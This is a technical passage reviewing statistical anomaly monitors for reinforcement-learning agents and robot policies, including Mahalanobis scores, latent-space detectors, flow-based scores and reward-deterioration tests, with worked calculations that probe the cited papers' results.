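A few extreme states in the reference data can distort an ordinary mean and covariance so much that those states no longer look anomalous. Suppose ten readings of one quantity are −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 10 and 10. The two tens are clearly wrong, but they raise the mean to 2 and the variance to 18.6. Under this fit, a reading of 10 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 3.4, which is below the 5% cut-off of 3.84 for one quantity, so it is not flagged.

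The robust version of the score fits the Gaussian to a subset of the points, using the minimum covariance determinant estimator. This estimator searches for the *h* points, out of *n*, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant grows with the volume that the points occupy, so the estimator favors the most tightly grouped points. In the example, setting *h* = 8 excludes both tens. The mean is then 0, the variance is 1, and a reading of 10 has a squared distance of 100.

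Trying every subset would take too long with thousands of states. The usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, fits a Gaussian to it, keeps the *h* points closest to that Gaussian and fits again. Each round lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged. Some starting subsets lead to a poor solution, so the algorithm repeats the procedure from many of them.

The tightest half of a Gaussian cloud has less variance than the whole cloud, so the raw covariance estimate is too small. With 50 features and *h* at half the states, this makes every squared distance about 19% too large and raises the false-alarm rate at the 67.5 cut-off from 5% to about 24%. Standard software multiplies the matrix by a correction factor derived for Gaussian data. But if the true features have a compact core and long tails, the corrected matrix still reflects the core and is too small for the tails.

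For an agent, states in the tails may come from good play. Suppose there are two features, and 80% of normal states form a round cluster with variance 1. The other 20%, perhaps from late in a game when few bricks remain, form similar clusters at 5 and −5 along the first feature. An ordinary fit gives the first feature a variance of 6. A late-stage state at (5, 0) then has a squared distance of 4.2, below the cut-off of 5.99 for two features. But a foreign state at (4, 0) scores 2.7, less than the 4 of an ordinary state at (0, 2), so the plain score ranks those two in the wrong order. A robust fit to the main cluster corrects the order by giving the foreign state 16. But it also gives the late-stage state 25, well above the cut-off, so the monitor raises an alarm throughout the late stage of every game.

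### What accuracy at a fixed threshold implies

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues test both versions on six Atari games with three kinds of anomaly: random noise added to the screen, small adversarial changes to the pixels computed to mislead the network, and frames from a different game. Half of the test states are anomalous, and the main results give accuracy at the 5% level.

The score can miss adversarial attacks, a limit that accuracy figures do not show directly. It measures how far a state's features are from the nearest Gaussian, whichever action that Gaussian belongs to. If an attack moves the features from the middle of the "left" cluster to the middle of the "right" cluster, the agent's action changes but the score stays low. Checking only the Gaussian of the chosen action would not help, since the agent now chooses "right". The monitor can catch an attack only if the altered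 features fall outside all the clusters, and an attacker who knows the monitor can try to avoid that.

Let *d* be the share of anomalous states that raise an alarm and *q* the false-alarm rate per state. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous states, accuracy is

$$A=\tfrac12\,\bigl(d+1-q\bigr).$$

If *q* really were 5%, even a monitor that caught every anomaly would reach an accuracy of only (1 + 0.95)/2 = 97.5%. The preprint reports accuracies as high as 99.8%, which require a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4%, less than a tenth of the nominal rate. That contradicts the claim that the score is chi-squared, but it is consistent with the upper bound. The invented pair of actions with a shared mean, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, would allow an accuracy of up to 99.75%.

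A rate that low means that the threshold is higher than the operator asked for, so the monitor misses anomalies that a true 5% threshold would have caught. These are the anomalies closest to normal play.

The formula also gives *d* − *q* = 2*A* − 1, so each accuracy determines the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but not the two rates themselves. The table applies this to some of the preprint's results on frames from other games, and its last column gives the range of AUROC values possible with each accuracy. Asterix is a game of collecting objects while dodging others, and Space Invaders is a shooting game.

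| Agent plays | Anomalous frames | Score | Accuracy (preprint) | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | Possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix | Plain | 50.4% | 0.8 points | 0.008 to 1 |
| Breakout | Asterix | Robust | 90.6% | 81.2 points | 0.812 to 1 |
| Asterix | Space Invaders | Robust | 46.4% | −7.2 points | 0 to 0.928 |

On Breakout, the plain score did no better than chance, with alarms almost equally likely on Breakout and Asterix frames. If the false-alarm rate was within its nominal 5%, at least 94% of the Asterix frames passed as normal, although the two games look clearly different to a person. Training a network only on Breakout does not require it to compute features that distinguish the games. Its features may also respond weakly to unfamiliar images, and Müller and Hein found in image classifiers that feature vectors with small norms tend to receive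 low anomaly scores.

The robust score caught at least 81% of the same frames, with a false-alarm rate of at most 18.8%. This result shows that the 50 retained directions contain the information needed to tell Asterix from Breakout, so the reduction from the full feature vector cannot by itself explain why the plain score failed.

The Asterix agent's monitor did worse than chance. It raised alarms on normal Asterix frames 7.2 percentage points more often than on Space Invaders frames, so its false-alarm rate was at least 7.2%, above the nominal 5%. Apart from chance variation in the test sample, the minimum-distance argument rules out such a result when the features are Gaussian and their means and covariances are fitted correctly. At least one of those conditions failed here. The monitor may have been flagging a rare but legitimate stage of the game, as in the example of the late-stage states,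 or the fit may have been poor for some actions.

False alarms depend only on the normal frames, so if Zhang and colleagues used the same fit and the same kind of normal frames for noise and adversarial changes, the robust score could not have exceeded 96.4% on Asterix for any anomaly. In that case, a very high accuracy on one anomaly also shows that the false-alarm rate in that game was low, so a poor accuracy on another anomaly in the same game must come from missed detections.

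### Better separation or a lower threshold

The increase from 50.4% to 90.6% on Breakout could come largely from a change of scale rather than from better separation of foreign and normal frames. The robust fit usually has a smaller covariance matrix, which makes all distances larger. Because the cut-off stays at 67.5, doubling every distance has the same effect as halving the cut-off.

Suppose corrupted reference states have made the plain covariance matrix twice as large as it should be in every direction. The average squared distance then falls from 50 to 25 for normal states and from 110 to 55 for foreign frames. Hardly any normal states and only about 9% of foreign frames exceed the alarm threshold of 67.5, so the accuracy is about 55%. With a robust fit that recovers the correct scale, 5% of normal states and more than 99% of foreign frames exceed it, and the accuracy is about 97%.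 The accuracy is about 42 points higher, but the AUROC is 0.998 under both fits because the order of the states is unchanged.

Lowering the plain score's threshold might have produced all of that improvement. The Breakout accuracies do not show whether it would have, because an accuracy of 50.4% is compatible with any AUROC from almost 0 to 1. A robust fit also changes the shape of the Gaussian, as in the two-feature example, and that can improve the ranking itself.

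The preprint repeats its tests at three significance levels. Raising the level lowers the threshold, which can only add alarms, so if accuracy falls, the false-alarm rate must have risen by at least twice as much. These tests don't settle the question, however, because with 50 features the level has little effect on the threshold. Raising the level from 1% to 10% lowers the threshold by 17%, from 76.2 to 63.2. In the example, the plain score needed a threshold half as large, which the chi-squared formula doesn't give at any level an operator would choose.

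To separate the two effects, one could set both scores' thresholds on held-out normal frames to give the same false-alarm rate, then compare how many foreign frames each score catches. Comparing their AUROCs would work nearly as well. Until someone makes such a comparison on the same fits, the 40-point gain is good evidence that the robust score works better with the chi-squared threshold, but weak evidence that it separates foreign frames from normal ones better.

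### Contaminated reference data

The main argument for a robust fit is that it tolerates bad reference data, which the preprint tests by contaminating 1% or 10% of the data. For the Breakout agent and Asterix frames, the robust score's accuracy fell from 87.9% with clean data to 48.3% with 1% contamination. This drop is surprising because the estimator can discard up to half of its points, so 1% contamination should have little effect.

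Fitting a separate Gaussian for each action may explain the collapse. Suppose the reference data hold 10,000 normal states, and the agent took one rare action in 100 of them. If 100 foreign frames are added and the policy responds to all of them with that action, only about 1% of the data is contaminated, but half of the rare action's 200 points are foreign. The tightest half of those points could well be the foreign frames, which may resemble one another more than the normal states do. The rare action's Gaussian is then centered on them, and because the score uses the nearest Gaussian, later frames of that kind pass as normal. The estimator's breakdown point, the share of bad data at which it can fail completely, applies to each action separately, not to the whole data set.

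Testing this explanation would require checking which actions the policy chose on the contaminating frames. Unstable fitting is another possible explanation. Two of the preprint's tables include the robust score for an agent playing Fishing Derby, with frames from the game Tutankham as the anomalies, at the same setting. The score is 62.0% in one table and 88.5% in the other. This 26.5-point gap is larger than many of the differences a reader would want to interpret, so any single entry warrants caution. The clean Breakout figures agree much better, at 90.6% in the main results and 87.9% in the contamination test.

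Zhang and colleagues also use the score during training, to filter out states that it flags before the agent learns from them.

### Calibrating the threshold on held-out states

The conformal version in the journal paper sets the threshold without using the chi-squared distribution. An operator holds out some normal states that were not used to fit the Gaussians and computes the full score for each, including the step that takes the minimum. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 999 held-out states, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If a new normal state is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 50 highest, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, or slightly less if scores tie.

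With conformal calibration, a bad fit still ranks anomalies badly but no longer distorts the false-alarm rate. Doubling every score also doubles the threshold, so the alarms don't change. Calibration therefore removes any advantage that a robust fit gains from scale alone.

The threshold must be set on states that were not used to fit the Gaussians, because a threshold taken from the fitted states would be far too low for new ones. In the example of the rare action with 200 recorded states, the fitted states have an average squared distance of almost exactly 50 from their Gaussian, while new ones average 67.6. The 5% rate is an average over all actions, so the monitor could raise an alarm on every state of an action that accounts for 2% of normal play and still meet the overall target. A separate threshold for each action would prevent this, but it would require at least 19 held-out states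 per action for a 5% rate, and many more for the threshold to be stable.

Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet in a game. Two successive Atari states usually share three of their four images, so 999 held-out states from one episode contain much less information than 999 states from different episodes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) predicts the range of an agent's returns, and it draws calibration data from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, to weaken the same kind of dependence between neighbouring steps.

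Drawing calibration states at random makes the sample more representative of past play as a whole, but the states within a new episode are still not independent. Suppose that episodes are equally long and that in one out of 20 the agent reaches a late level where every state scores high. A threshold calibrated on a random mixture of states can then have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% while raising no alarms in 19 episodes and a continuous alarm in the twentieth. The number of recorded episodes therefore matters more to the operator than the number of states.

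### How far foreign frames resemble real faults

The test measures whether the score can recognise an input unrelated to the task, such as an Asterix image given to a Breakout agent. A deployed agent would not be expected to receive such an image, but a version of the score failed to recognise the unrelated input on two of the pairs in the table. *RL Anomaly Detection*, a summary on a co-author's website of the paper by Müller, Illium and colleagues, argues more broadly that tests in this field often rely on overly simple scenarios and miss what is difficult about sequential decisions. The control and driving tasks in the journal version are closer to settings where an operator would want a monitor.

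A more basic limit of frame-by-frame scores in any of these settings is that they ignore the order of frames. If the ball in Breakout began to bounce at the wrong angle, each screen could still look normal on its own. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) define the problem in terms of transitions, the steps from one state to the next. A transition is out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Their conformal detector uses the reconstruction loss of a learned transition model, which measures how poorly the model reproduces its input.

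## Particle accelerators and robot hands: Gaussian scores in a learned latent space

The Atari monitors take a policy's features as they come, and those features may be far from Gaussian. An alternative is to train a separate model that turns normal observations into vectors that roughly follow a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Such a vector *z* is a latent code, and the space of possible codes is the latent space. Because the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is the identity, the squared Mahalanobis distance is simply the squared length of the code:

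$$S(x)=\lVert z(x)\rVert^{2}=\sum_i z_i(x)^2.$$

An observation unlike the reference data should get a code far from the origin, but training does not guarantee this because it shapes only the codes of normal observations.

### A beam line with 22 magnets

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated particle accelerator. At each control step, an agent sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam as it travels down a pipe. Changing one magnet alters the beam everywhere downstream. The agent observes the beam's horizontal and vertical radius, and the slope of each, at 4,000 positions along the pipe, so its state contains 16,000 numbers.

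Saxena and Scheinker trained this agent with reinforcement learning. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the beam stays narrow and smooth and exits the section round, parallel and at the right size. During training, the starting beam varied from episode to episode, but the magnets never changed position. In the test, one magnet slides along the pipe. The beam then develops sharp bulges, and where it grows as wide as the pipe, particles hit the wall. The policy was never trained on such beams, so its settings may make the beam worse.

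### The variational autoencoder

The monitor's codes come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder reads an observation *x* and outputs a small Gaussian in latent space, with a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) in each direction. The training procedure draws a random code from that Gaussian, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from it. The loss that training minimises has two parts:

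$$\text{loss}=\text{reconstruction error}+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

The first part favors codes that preserve the observation. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian, pulls every code toward the origin and every variance toward 1. Once deployed, the monitor uses the mean μ(*x*) as the code and ignores the variance.

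Saxena and Scheinker compress each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three. They also tried two numbers, but the decoder rebuilt the beams less accurately and the compressed codes were clearly not Gaussian. Their reference data are 680,000 simulated beam profiles, with another 20,000 held back for validation and testing.

Saxena and Scheinker set λ to 0.001, which makes the pull toward the origin weak. Moving a code from the origin to a distance of 5 adds 12.5 to the divergence but only 0.0125 to the loss. If spreading the codes apart reduces the reconstruction error by more than that, training will spread them. The codes of normal beams may therefore be wider than the standard Gaussian that the monitor compares them with. Saxena and Scheinker note that the mean and covariance can instead be estimated from the codes of the training beams. This would take almost no computation with 680,000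 codes, but they assume a standard Gaussian in the reported test.

Saxena and Scheinker generated the reference beams by randomly perturbing magnet settings that an expert had tuned and computing the resulting beams, so these did not come from the agent's training either. A large score therefore means that a beam is unlike those near the expert's setting, even if it is familiar to the agent. Early in an episode, the magnets may be badly set and the beam ragged. The agent has practised on such beams, but the monitor may flag them and take control away when fast correction is most useful.

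### One magnet moved by a metre

In the test, Saxena and Scheinker plot the codes of 8,192 normal beams and of 128 beams recorded while one magnet moved by a metre. The normal codes form a compact cloud, and the other codes trace a path out of it as the magnet moves further. They describe the plotted Mahalanobis values as roughly 2 to 4 for the central region of normal beams and about 5 to 6 at high drift.

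The strength of this evidence depends on whether those values are squared. The paper uses the squared Mahalanobis distance to define its score and switching rule, but labels the plotted values only as the Mahalanobis distance. For a standard Gaussian in three dimensions, the two readings give very different answers.

| Plotted value | Share of normal codes further out, if squared | Share further out, if not squared |
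|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 26% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.0015% |
| 6 | 11% | 0.000007% |

If the values are squared, the beams at high drift are unremarkable, because between 900 and 1,400 of the 8,192 normal beams would lie at least as far out. A 5% false-alarm rate per step would require a threshold of 7.8, which would miss every beam with a score of 5 to 6. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch them but would also take control from the agent in 17% of normal steps.

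If the values are not squared, 5 and 6 are extreme for a standard Gaussian, but the normal values also look too large. Codes from a standard Gaussian in three dimensions lie 1.6 from the origin on average, so normal values centred on 3 would mean that the codes spread almost twice as widely as assumed, which the small λ would allow. With that wider spread, about 7% of normal beams would lie beyond 5 and about 2% beyond 6. The squared reading fits the normal beams better, since squared distances in three dimensions average 3. Under either reading, the separation is weaker than the picture of a path leaving a cloud suggests.

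Saxena and Scheinker give no threshold, false-alarm rate or detection rate, and the appendices contain only the reward and the training details of the agent and the autoencoder. The only evidence for the monitor is therefore one example in which a single magnet drifts.

### Handing control to a slower controller

When the score exceeds the threshold, control passes from the agent to extremum seeking, a method that needs no model of the accelerator. It varies all the magnet settings slightly, measures how beam quality responds, and moves toward settings that improve it. The version used here limits the size of each change. It can adapt to a moving magnet, but with 22 settings it may be slow or stop at settings that are only locally best. To save time, it starts from the settings the agent recommends. If that recommendation is based on the unfamiliar beam, the search starts from an action that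 the monitor has flagged as unreliable.

The switch compares each beam's score with a single threshold and has no memory. If extremum seeking brings the beam back to normal while the magnet is still out of place, the score falls below the threshold and the agent takes over again, though its policy never learned to handle the displaced magnet. The beam may then deteriorate until the monitor switches back, and the cycle can repeat. Setting a lower threshold for returning control to the agent than for removing it would make this less frequent, as would a minimum time on the fallback controller. A test of the complete loop would show whether such cycling occurs, but Saxena and Scheinker leave that to future work.

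Extremum seeking needs a measurement of beam quality at every step, with the same objective as the agent's reward, so the monitor could watch that measurement directly. The latent code may still give an earlier warning if the beam becomes unusual before its quality drops, but the paper does not compare the two.

### What a short code leaves out

An autoencoder with a short code keeps the information that helps it reconstruct normal observations. The code may leave out a quantity that hardly varies in normal operation, because the decoder can fill in its usual value, but a fault may change that quantity.

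Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, both with a mean of zero, and the first has a standard deviation of 1 while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. A one-number code would keep the first and drop the second. The observation (0, 5) then gets the code 0 and the lowest possible anomaly score, although its second number is 50 standard deviations from its mean.

The reconstruction error can reveal information missing from the code. In the example, the decoder outputs (0, 0), which misses the observation by 5. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the full squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of two terms: the distance within the code, and the squared reconstruction error divided by the noise variance. The second term here is 25/0.01 = 2,500. In the accelerator test, the reconstruction error also rose as the magnet moved, but the switch uses only the distance in latent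 space.

### Flow models and the logpZO score

A flow model avoids short codes because its code has as many numbers as the observation. It learns a velocity for every point in space, and following those velocities carries normal observations to a standard Gaussian. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built the logpZO score on such a model. To train it, they pair an observation *o* with random Gaussian noise *Z* and draw a straight line between them. At a point a fraction *s* of the way along, the network *f* learns to predict the direction of travel:

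$$o_s=o+s(Z-o),\qquad f(o_s,s)\approx Z-o.$$

Many such lines cross at any point, so the network learns their average direction. To score a new observation, the monitor follows the learned velocity from that observation at *s* = 0 to an end point at *s* = 1. The score is the squared length of the end point.

Xu and colleagues also describe a single-step shortcut, *z* = *o* + *f*(*o*, 0), which produces a different score. At *s* = 0, the network receives *o* itself and is trained to predict *Z* − *o*, where *Z* is independent of *o* and averages zero. The best prediction is therefore −*o*, so a perfectly trained network gives every familiar observation the code *o* − *o* = 0, and the codes do not follow a Gaussian. The one-step score is a prediction error that measures how badly the network reproduces −*o*. It can still detect unfamiliar observations, since the network was trained only on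 familiar ones, but the length of the code cannot be interpreted as a distance within a Gaussian.

Even the full path does not give the probability density of the observation. The formula for that density is

$$\log p(o)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial o}\right|,$$

where the last term accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space around *o*. The logpZO score uses only the first term, because the second is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

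Leaving out the second term can hide an anomaly. For example, a gripper's recorded position in normal runs might always be close to −1 (closed) or 1 (open), equally often. In one dimension, an ideal flow keeps the order of the points, so it must map 0, the midpoint of the readings, to 0, the midpoint of the Gaussian. A gripper jammed at 0 therefore gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though that position never occurs in normal runs. The second term would reveal the anomaly, because the flow squeezes the whole empty gap between the two groups of readings into a tiny interval around the origin.

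### Normal codes are far from the origin

A standard Gaussian is densest at the origin, but in many dimensions almost none of its samples fall near there. The squared length of a code with *k* numbers has mean *k* and standard deviation √(2*k*). With 100 dimensions, a normal code has a squared length of about 100, give or take 14, and only about 7 in a million fall below 50. A code at the origin is therefore extremely unusual, yet it gets a score of 0, the most normal value possible.

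Faults that remove variation can produce such codes. If a sensor starts reporting the average of ten independent readings, and the flow is roughly linear, the code is the average of ten codes. Its expected squared length is 10, far below that of any real observation. Xu and colleagues raise alarms only on high scores, but an alarm on unusually low scores as well would catch this fault.

High dimension also weakens the ordinary alarm. The robots' observations contain from 274 to 6,732 numbers. If an anomaly shifts one direction of the code by 5 standard deviations and leaves the rest normal, the same calculation as for image features gives an AUROC of about 0.77 with 274 numbers and 0.56 with 6,732.

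These arguments apply to codes that follow a Gaussian, and therefore to the full path. For the one-step score, the expected value for familiar observations is zero. The problem is mild in the accelerator's three dimensions because normal codes often lie near the origin.

### Detecting failures of robot arms

Xu and colleagues tested logpZO on policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. These policies receive no reward, so they are not reinforcement-learning agents. But the score depends only on observations, so a monitor could compute it for either kind of policy.

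The threshold changes during a run. Xu and colleagues compute the average score at each time step from one set of successful runs. They then measure each run's largest departure from that average in a second set, and use the 95th percentile of these departures to set the margin above the average. This should limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. In simulation, they used 523 to 693 successful runs to set the margin for policies that generate actions with a flow model. They had only 70 to 90 for diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step, but that was still enough for the 5% target. On real robots, they had 12 to 23. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

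The simulation tests compared nine scores on four tasks, with and without a 10-centimetre camera shift during the run. logpZO had the best accuracy in 9 of 16 comparisons according to the results figure, or 10 according to the text. On two real-robot tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, it was best in 7 of 12. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes that raised no alarm. When the best score was picked separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, so no single score can have averaged more than that.

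Later tests showed larger differences between tasks. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, logpZO's balanced accuracy averaged 0.69 over five tasks, ranging from 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped block to 0.92 for pushing a chair. Judging each time step alone raised alarms in most successful runs. Adding up the scores over a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

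Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) report the two shares separately in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They set thresholds on successful runs in unchanged scenes and used the one-step version of logpZO. The last column shows their own score, which measures how much two separately trained copies of the policy disagree about the next actions.

| Test | Failures flagged by logpZO | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of the disagreement score |
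|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, nothing changed | about 19% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Simulated household tasks, scene changed | 99% | 37% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Real arm, new objects in the background | 90% | 49% | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The household tests changed conditions such as the lighting, camera position and object layout. logpZO detected nearly every failure, but it also raised an alarm in 63% of successful runs. The threshold was meant to limit these false alarms to about 10%, but that limit holds only for runs like those used for calibration. The score correctly marked the scenes as new but did not show which ones the policy could still handle. When nothing changed, logpZO missed most failures, even though the policy failed in 80% of runs.

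Some of the gap may have other causes. Römer and colleagues fitted their flow model to the inner activations of a large vision-language model, a different input from the original tests, and they compared logpZO with their own method. Xu and colleagues also observed that learned scores sometimes rely on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper is open, and make little use of the camera images. A flow model preserves all the information in its input, but its score may still be insensitive to some of it.

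### Steering a robot hand back to familiar states

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, turn logpZO from an alarm into a reward. They begin with a policy trained by imitation and leave its network unchanged. For each action taken at time *t*, they compute the logpZO score *U* of the next state and convert it into a reward:

$$r^{U}_t=-\frac{\log U(s_{t+1})-m}{d},$$

where *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of log *U* over earlier runs of the policy. A more familiar next state earns a higher reward. They add a second reward for completing the task, rescaled in the same way so that neither dominates.

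A set of five networks then learns to estimate the sum of future rewards that follows each action, with later rewards counting for less. The policy generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At each step, GUARD shifts the action slightly in the direction that raises the estimated sum. Because the score of the current state often rises only once a grasp has begun to fail, GUARD uses the estimate of future rewards, which can guide the policy toward a firmer grip several time steps earlier.

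Gupta and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks for a robot hand: moving a ball, turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door. The right-hand column shows the results with random noise added to the hand's actions.

| Method | Average success | Average success with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 60% | 41% |
| Same steering, task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Direct reduction of an anomaly score | 72% | 52% |
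| Steering through predicted outcomes (DynaGuide) | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same steering method without the anomaly reward. The anomaly reward adds 30 percentage points in both conditions. The gain does not depend much on logpZO. On the door task, GUARD succeeded in 95% of attempts with logpZO and in 89% to 91% with three other anomaly scores. With a fourth alternative, the error of a model that predicts the next state, success fell to 61%.

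Using the score as a reward, rather than as an alarm, could steer the agent towards unusually average states at the expense of finishing the task. If *U* comes from the full path, normal codes lie well away from the origin, but the reward keeps growing as the code approaches it. With *d* = 0.5, a state whose score is a tenth of the usual value earns an extra 4.6 at every step. If 10% of steps count as successful, the rescaled task reward is only 3.3 higher for a successful step than for an unsuccessful one. The results show no sign that the agent favoured such states. Gupta and colleagues checked familiarity with a separate score, random network distillation, which measures the error of a network trained on familiar data to imitate a fixed random network. In successful runs without noise, the average score fell from 38.5 for the imitation policy to 3.2 for GUARD.

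They then used a real 16-joint hand to manipulate a screwdriver, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The imitation policy had copied demonstrations from a simulated expert trained by reinforcement learning, and GUARD was also trained entirely in simulation. Success rose from 20% to 60% when the hand had to keep turning the screwdriver, and from 70% to 95% when it had to point the screwdriver downward below the palm, but fell from 30% to 10% with the palm facing up. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, only the first difference is clearly larger than chance would explain (*p* ≈ 0.02, against 0.09 and 0.24).

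Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor palm-up result to inaccurate simulation of contact between the fingers and the screwdriver. On the real hand, the screwdriver often rotated partway through the movement. This rarely happened in simulation, so the networks that estimate future rewards were trained on few examples of it and could not steer the hand back.

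## Simulated robots: testing whether rewards have fallen

A Gaussian score on observations can rise even when the agent performs as well as before. If operators also record rewards in deployment, a monitor can test directly whether the agent is doing worse. In *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed such a test for agents that repeat the same task. They published the final version a year later as *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They tried the test on three simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), making a two-dimensional cheetah run (HalfCheetah) and making a humanoid walk (Humanoid).

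### An episode as one vector of rewards

The simplest test compares the average of recent rewards with the average in the reference data. Standard tests for whether a drop is larger than chance would explain assume that rewards are independent and identically distributed. Rewards within an episode usually violate both assumptions. In HalfCheetah, rewards remain correlated across hundreds of steps, and their variance changes throughout the episode.

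Reducing each episode to its average reward avoids this problem, because separate episodes can be independent even when the steps within them are not. But the monitor then has to wait for an episode to end, and the average gives steps with very noisy rewards as much weight as steps whose rewards hardly vary.

Greenberg and Mannor instead treat the *T* rewards of an episode as one vector *x* and estimate its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from reference episodes. A Gaussian monitor computes the same two quantities, but the entries of its vector are parts of one state rather than rewards at different times. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so its covariance matrix would have 500,500 distinct entries. Averaging the rewards over intervals of 25 steps reduces each episode to 40 numbers and the matrix to 820 distinct entries.

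### Weights from the inverse covariance

Suppose a fault lowers the mean reward at every step by the same amount ε and leaves the covariance unchanged. Greenberg and Mannor call this uniform degradation. If the rewards are Gaussian, we can compare how probable an episode is under normal operation and under the fault:

$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{normal})}{p(x\mid\text{fault})}=\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

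where **1** is a vector of ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the best test raises an alarm when this ratio is low: no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often. The rewards affect the ratio only through a weighted sum,

$$s(x)=w^{\top}x,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1.$$

The uniform degradation test therefore computes *s* and raises an alarm when *s* is too low. Each step's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. The weights do not depend on ε, so the same test is optimal for a fall of any size. To test several episodes together, the monitor adds up their scores. For an unfinished episode, the monitor inverts only the part of the covariance matrix that covers the steps so far.

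If the rewards are uncorrelated, each step's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its reward. For example, an episode might have two uncorrelated steps, one with reward variance 1 and the other with variance 100, and a fault might lower both rewards by 1. If the monitor tests ten episodes with a false-alarm rate of 5%, its threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below the normal mean.

The plain mean gives both steps equal weight. The return falls by 2 per episode and has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10. Over ten episodes, the total falls by 20, which is only 0.63 times its standard deviation of 31.8. The chance of detection is Φ(0.63 − 1.645), or 15.5%.

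The weighted test gives the quiet step a weight of 1 and the noisy step a weight of 0.01. Its score falls by 1.01 per episode and has a standard deviation of 1.005. Over ten episodes, the total falls by 3.18 standard deviations, so the chance of detection is Φ(3.18 − 1.645), or 93.7%. Using the quiet step alone would give 93.5%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring the noisy step.

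### What holds without a Gaussian

The proof that no test does better requires Gaussian rewards. Greenberg and Mannor also prove a weaker result that doesn't. When the monitor adds up many independent episodes, the central limit theorem makes both totals approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the rewards. For a small fall of ε per step over a large number *K* of episodes, the chances of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate approach

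$$\underbrace{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon T\sqrt K}{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf 1}}-1.645\right)}_{\text{plain mean}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{K\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}-1.645\right)}_{\text{weighted test}}.$$

With enough episodes, the weighted test is therefore at least as good as the plain mean at detecting a uniform fall in rewards, although some other test might be better than both. This guarantee doesn't cover a single episode with non-Gaussian rewards.

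The formula also tells us how many more episodes the plain mean needs to match the weighted test. The ratio is

$$G^{2}=\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf 1)}{T^{2}}.$$

In the two-step example, *G*² = 1.01 × 101 / 4 ≈ 25.5, so a test using the plain mean needs about 255 episodes to match the weighted test with ten.

Greenberg and Mannor show that *G*² equals 1 plus a sum of squared differences between the variances along the principal components of Σ, each multiplied by a coefficient. Some coefficients can be zero, although they state that all are positive, so unequal variances along the components do not guarantee an improvement. For example, two steps with equal variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along their principal components, but the weighted test gives both steps the same weight and is identical to the plain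 mean. The weighted test improves on the mean only if the rows of the covariance matrix have different sums, which requires some steps to be noisier than others or more strongly correlated with the rest. Correlation that is the same throughout the episode brings almost no gain.

### Correlated steps and negative weights

Correlation can also make a weight negative. Suppose an early reward has variance 1, a late one has variance 4, and their correlation is 0.9. The weights are 2.89 for the early reward and −1.05 for the late one. The late reward largely repeats the random variation of the early one at twice the size, so subtracting part of it cancels noise. When both rewards fall by the same amount, the weighted test needs only a quarter as many episodes as the plain mean.

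The weighted test is optimal for one pattern of degradation, but if a fault lowers only the late reward, the negative weight on that reward makes the score rise. With a fall of 1 over ten episodes, the weighted test would raise an alarm only about once in 50,000 attempts, far less often than its 5% false-alarm rate. The plain mean would detect the same fault 29% of the time.

### Partial and mixed tests

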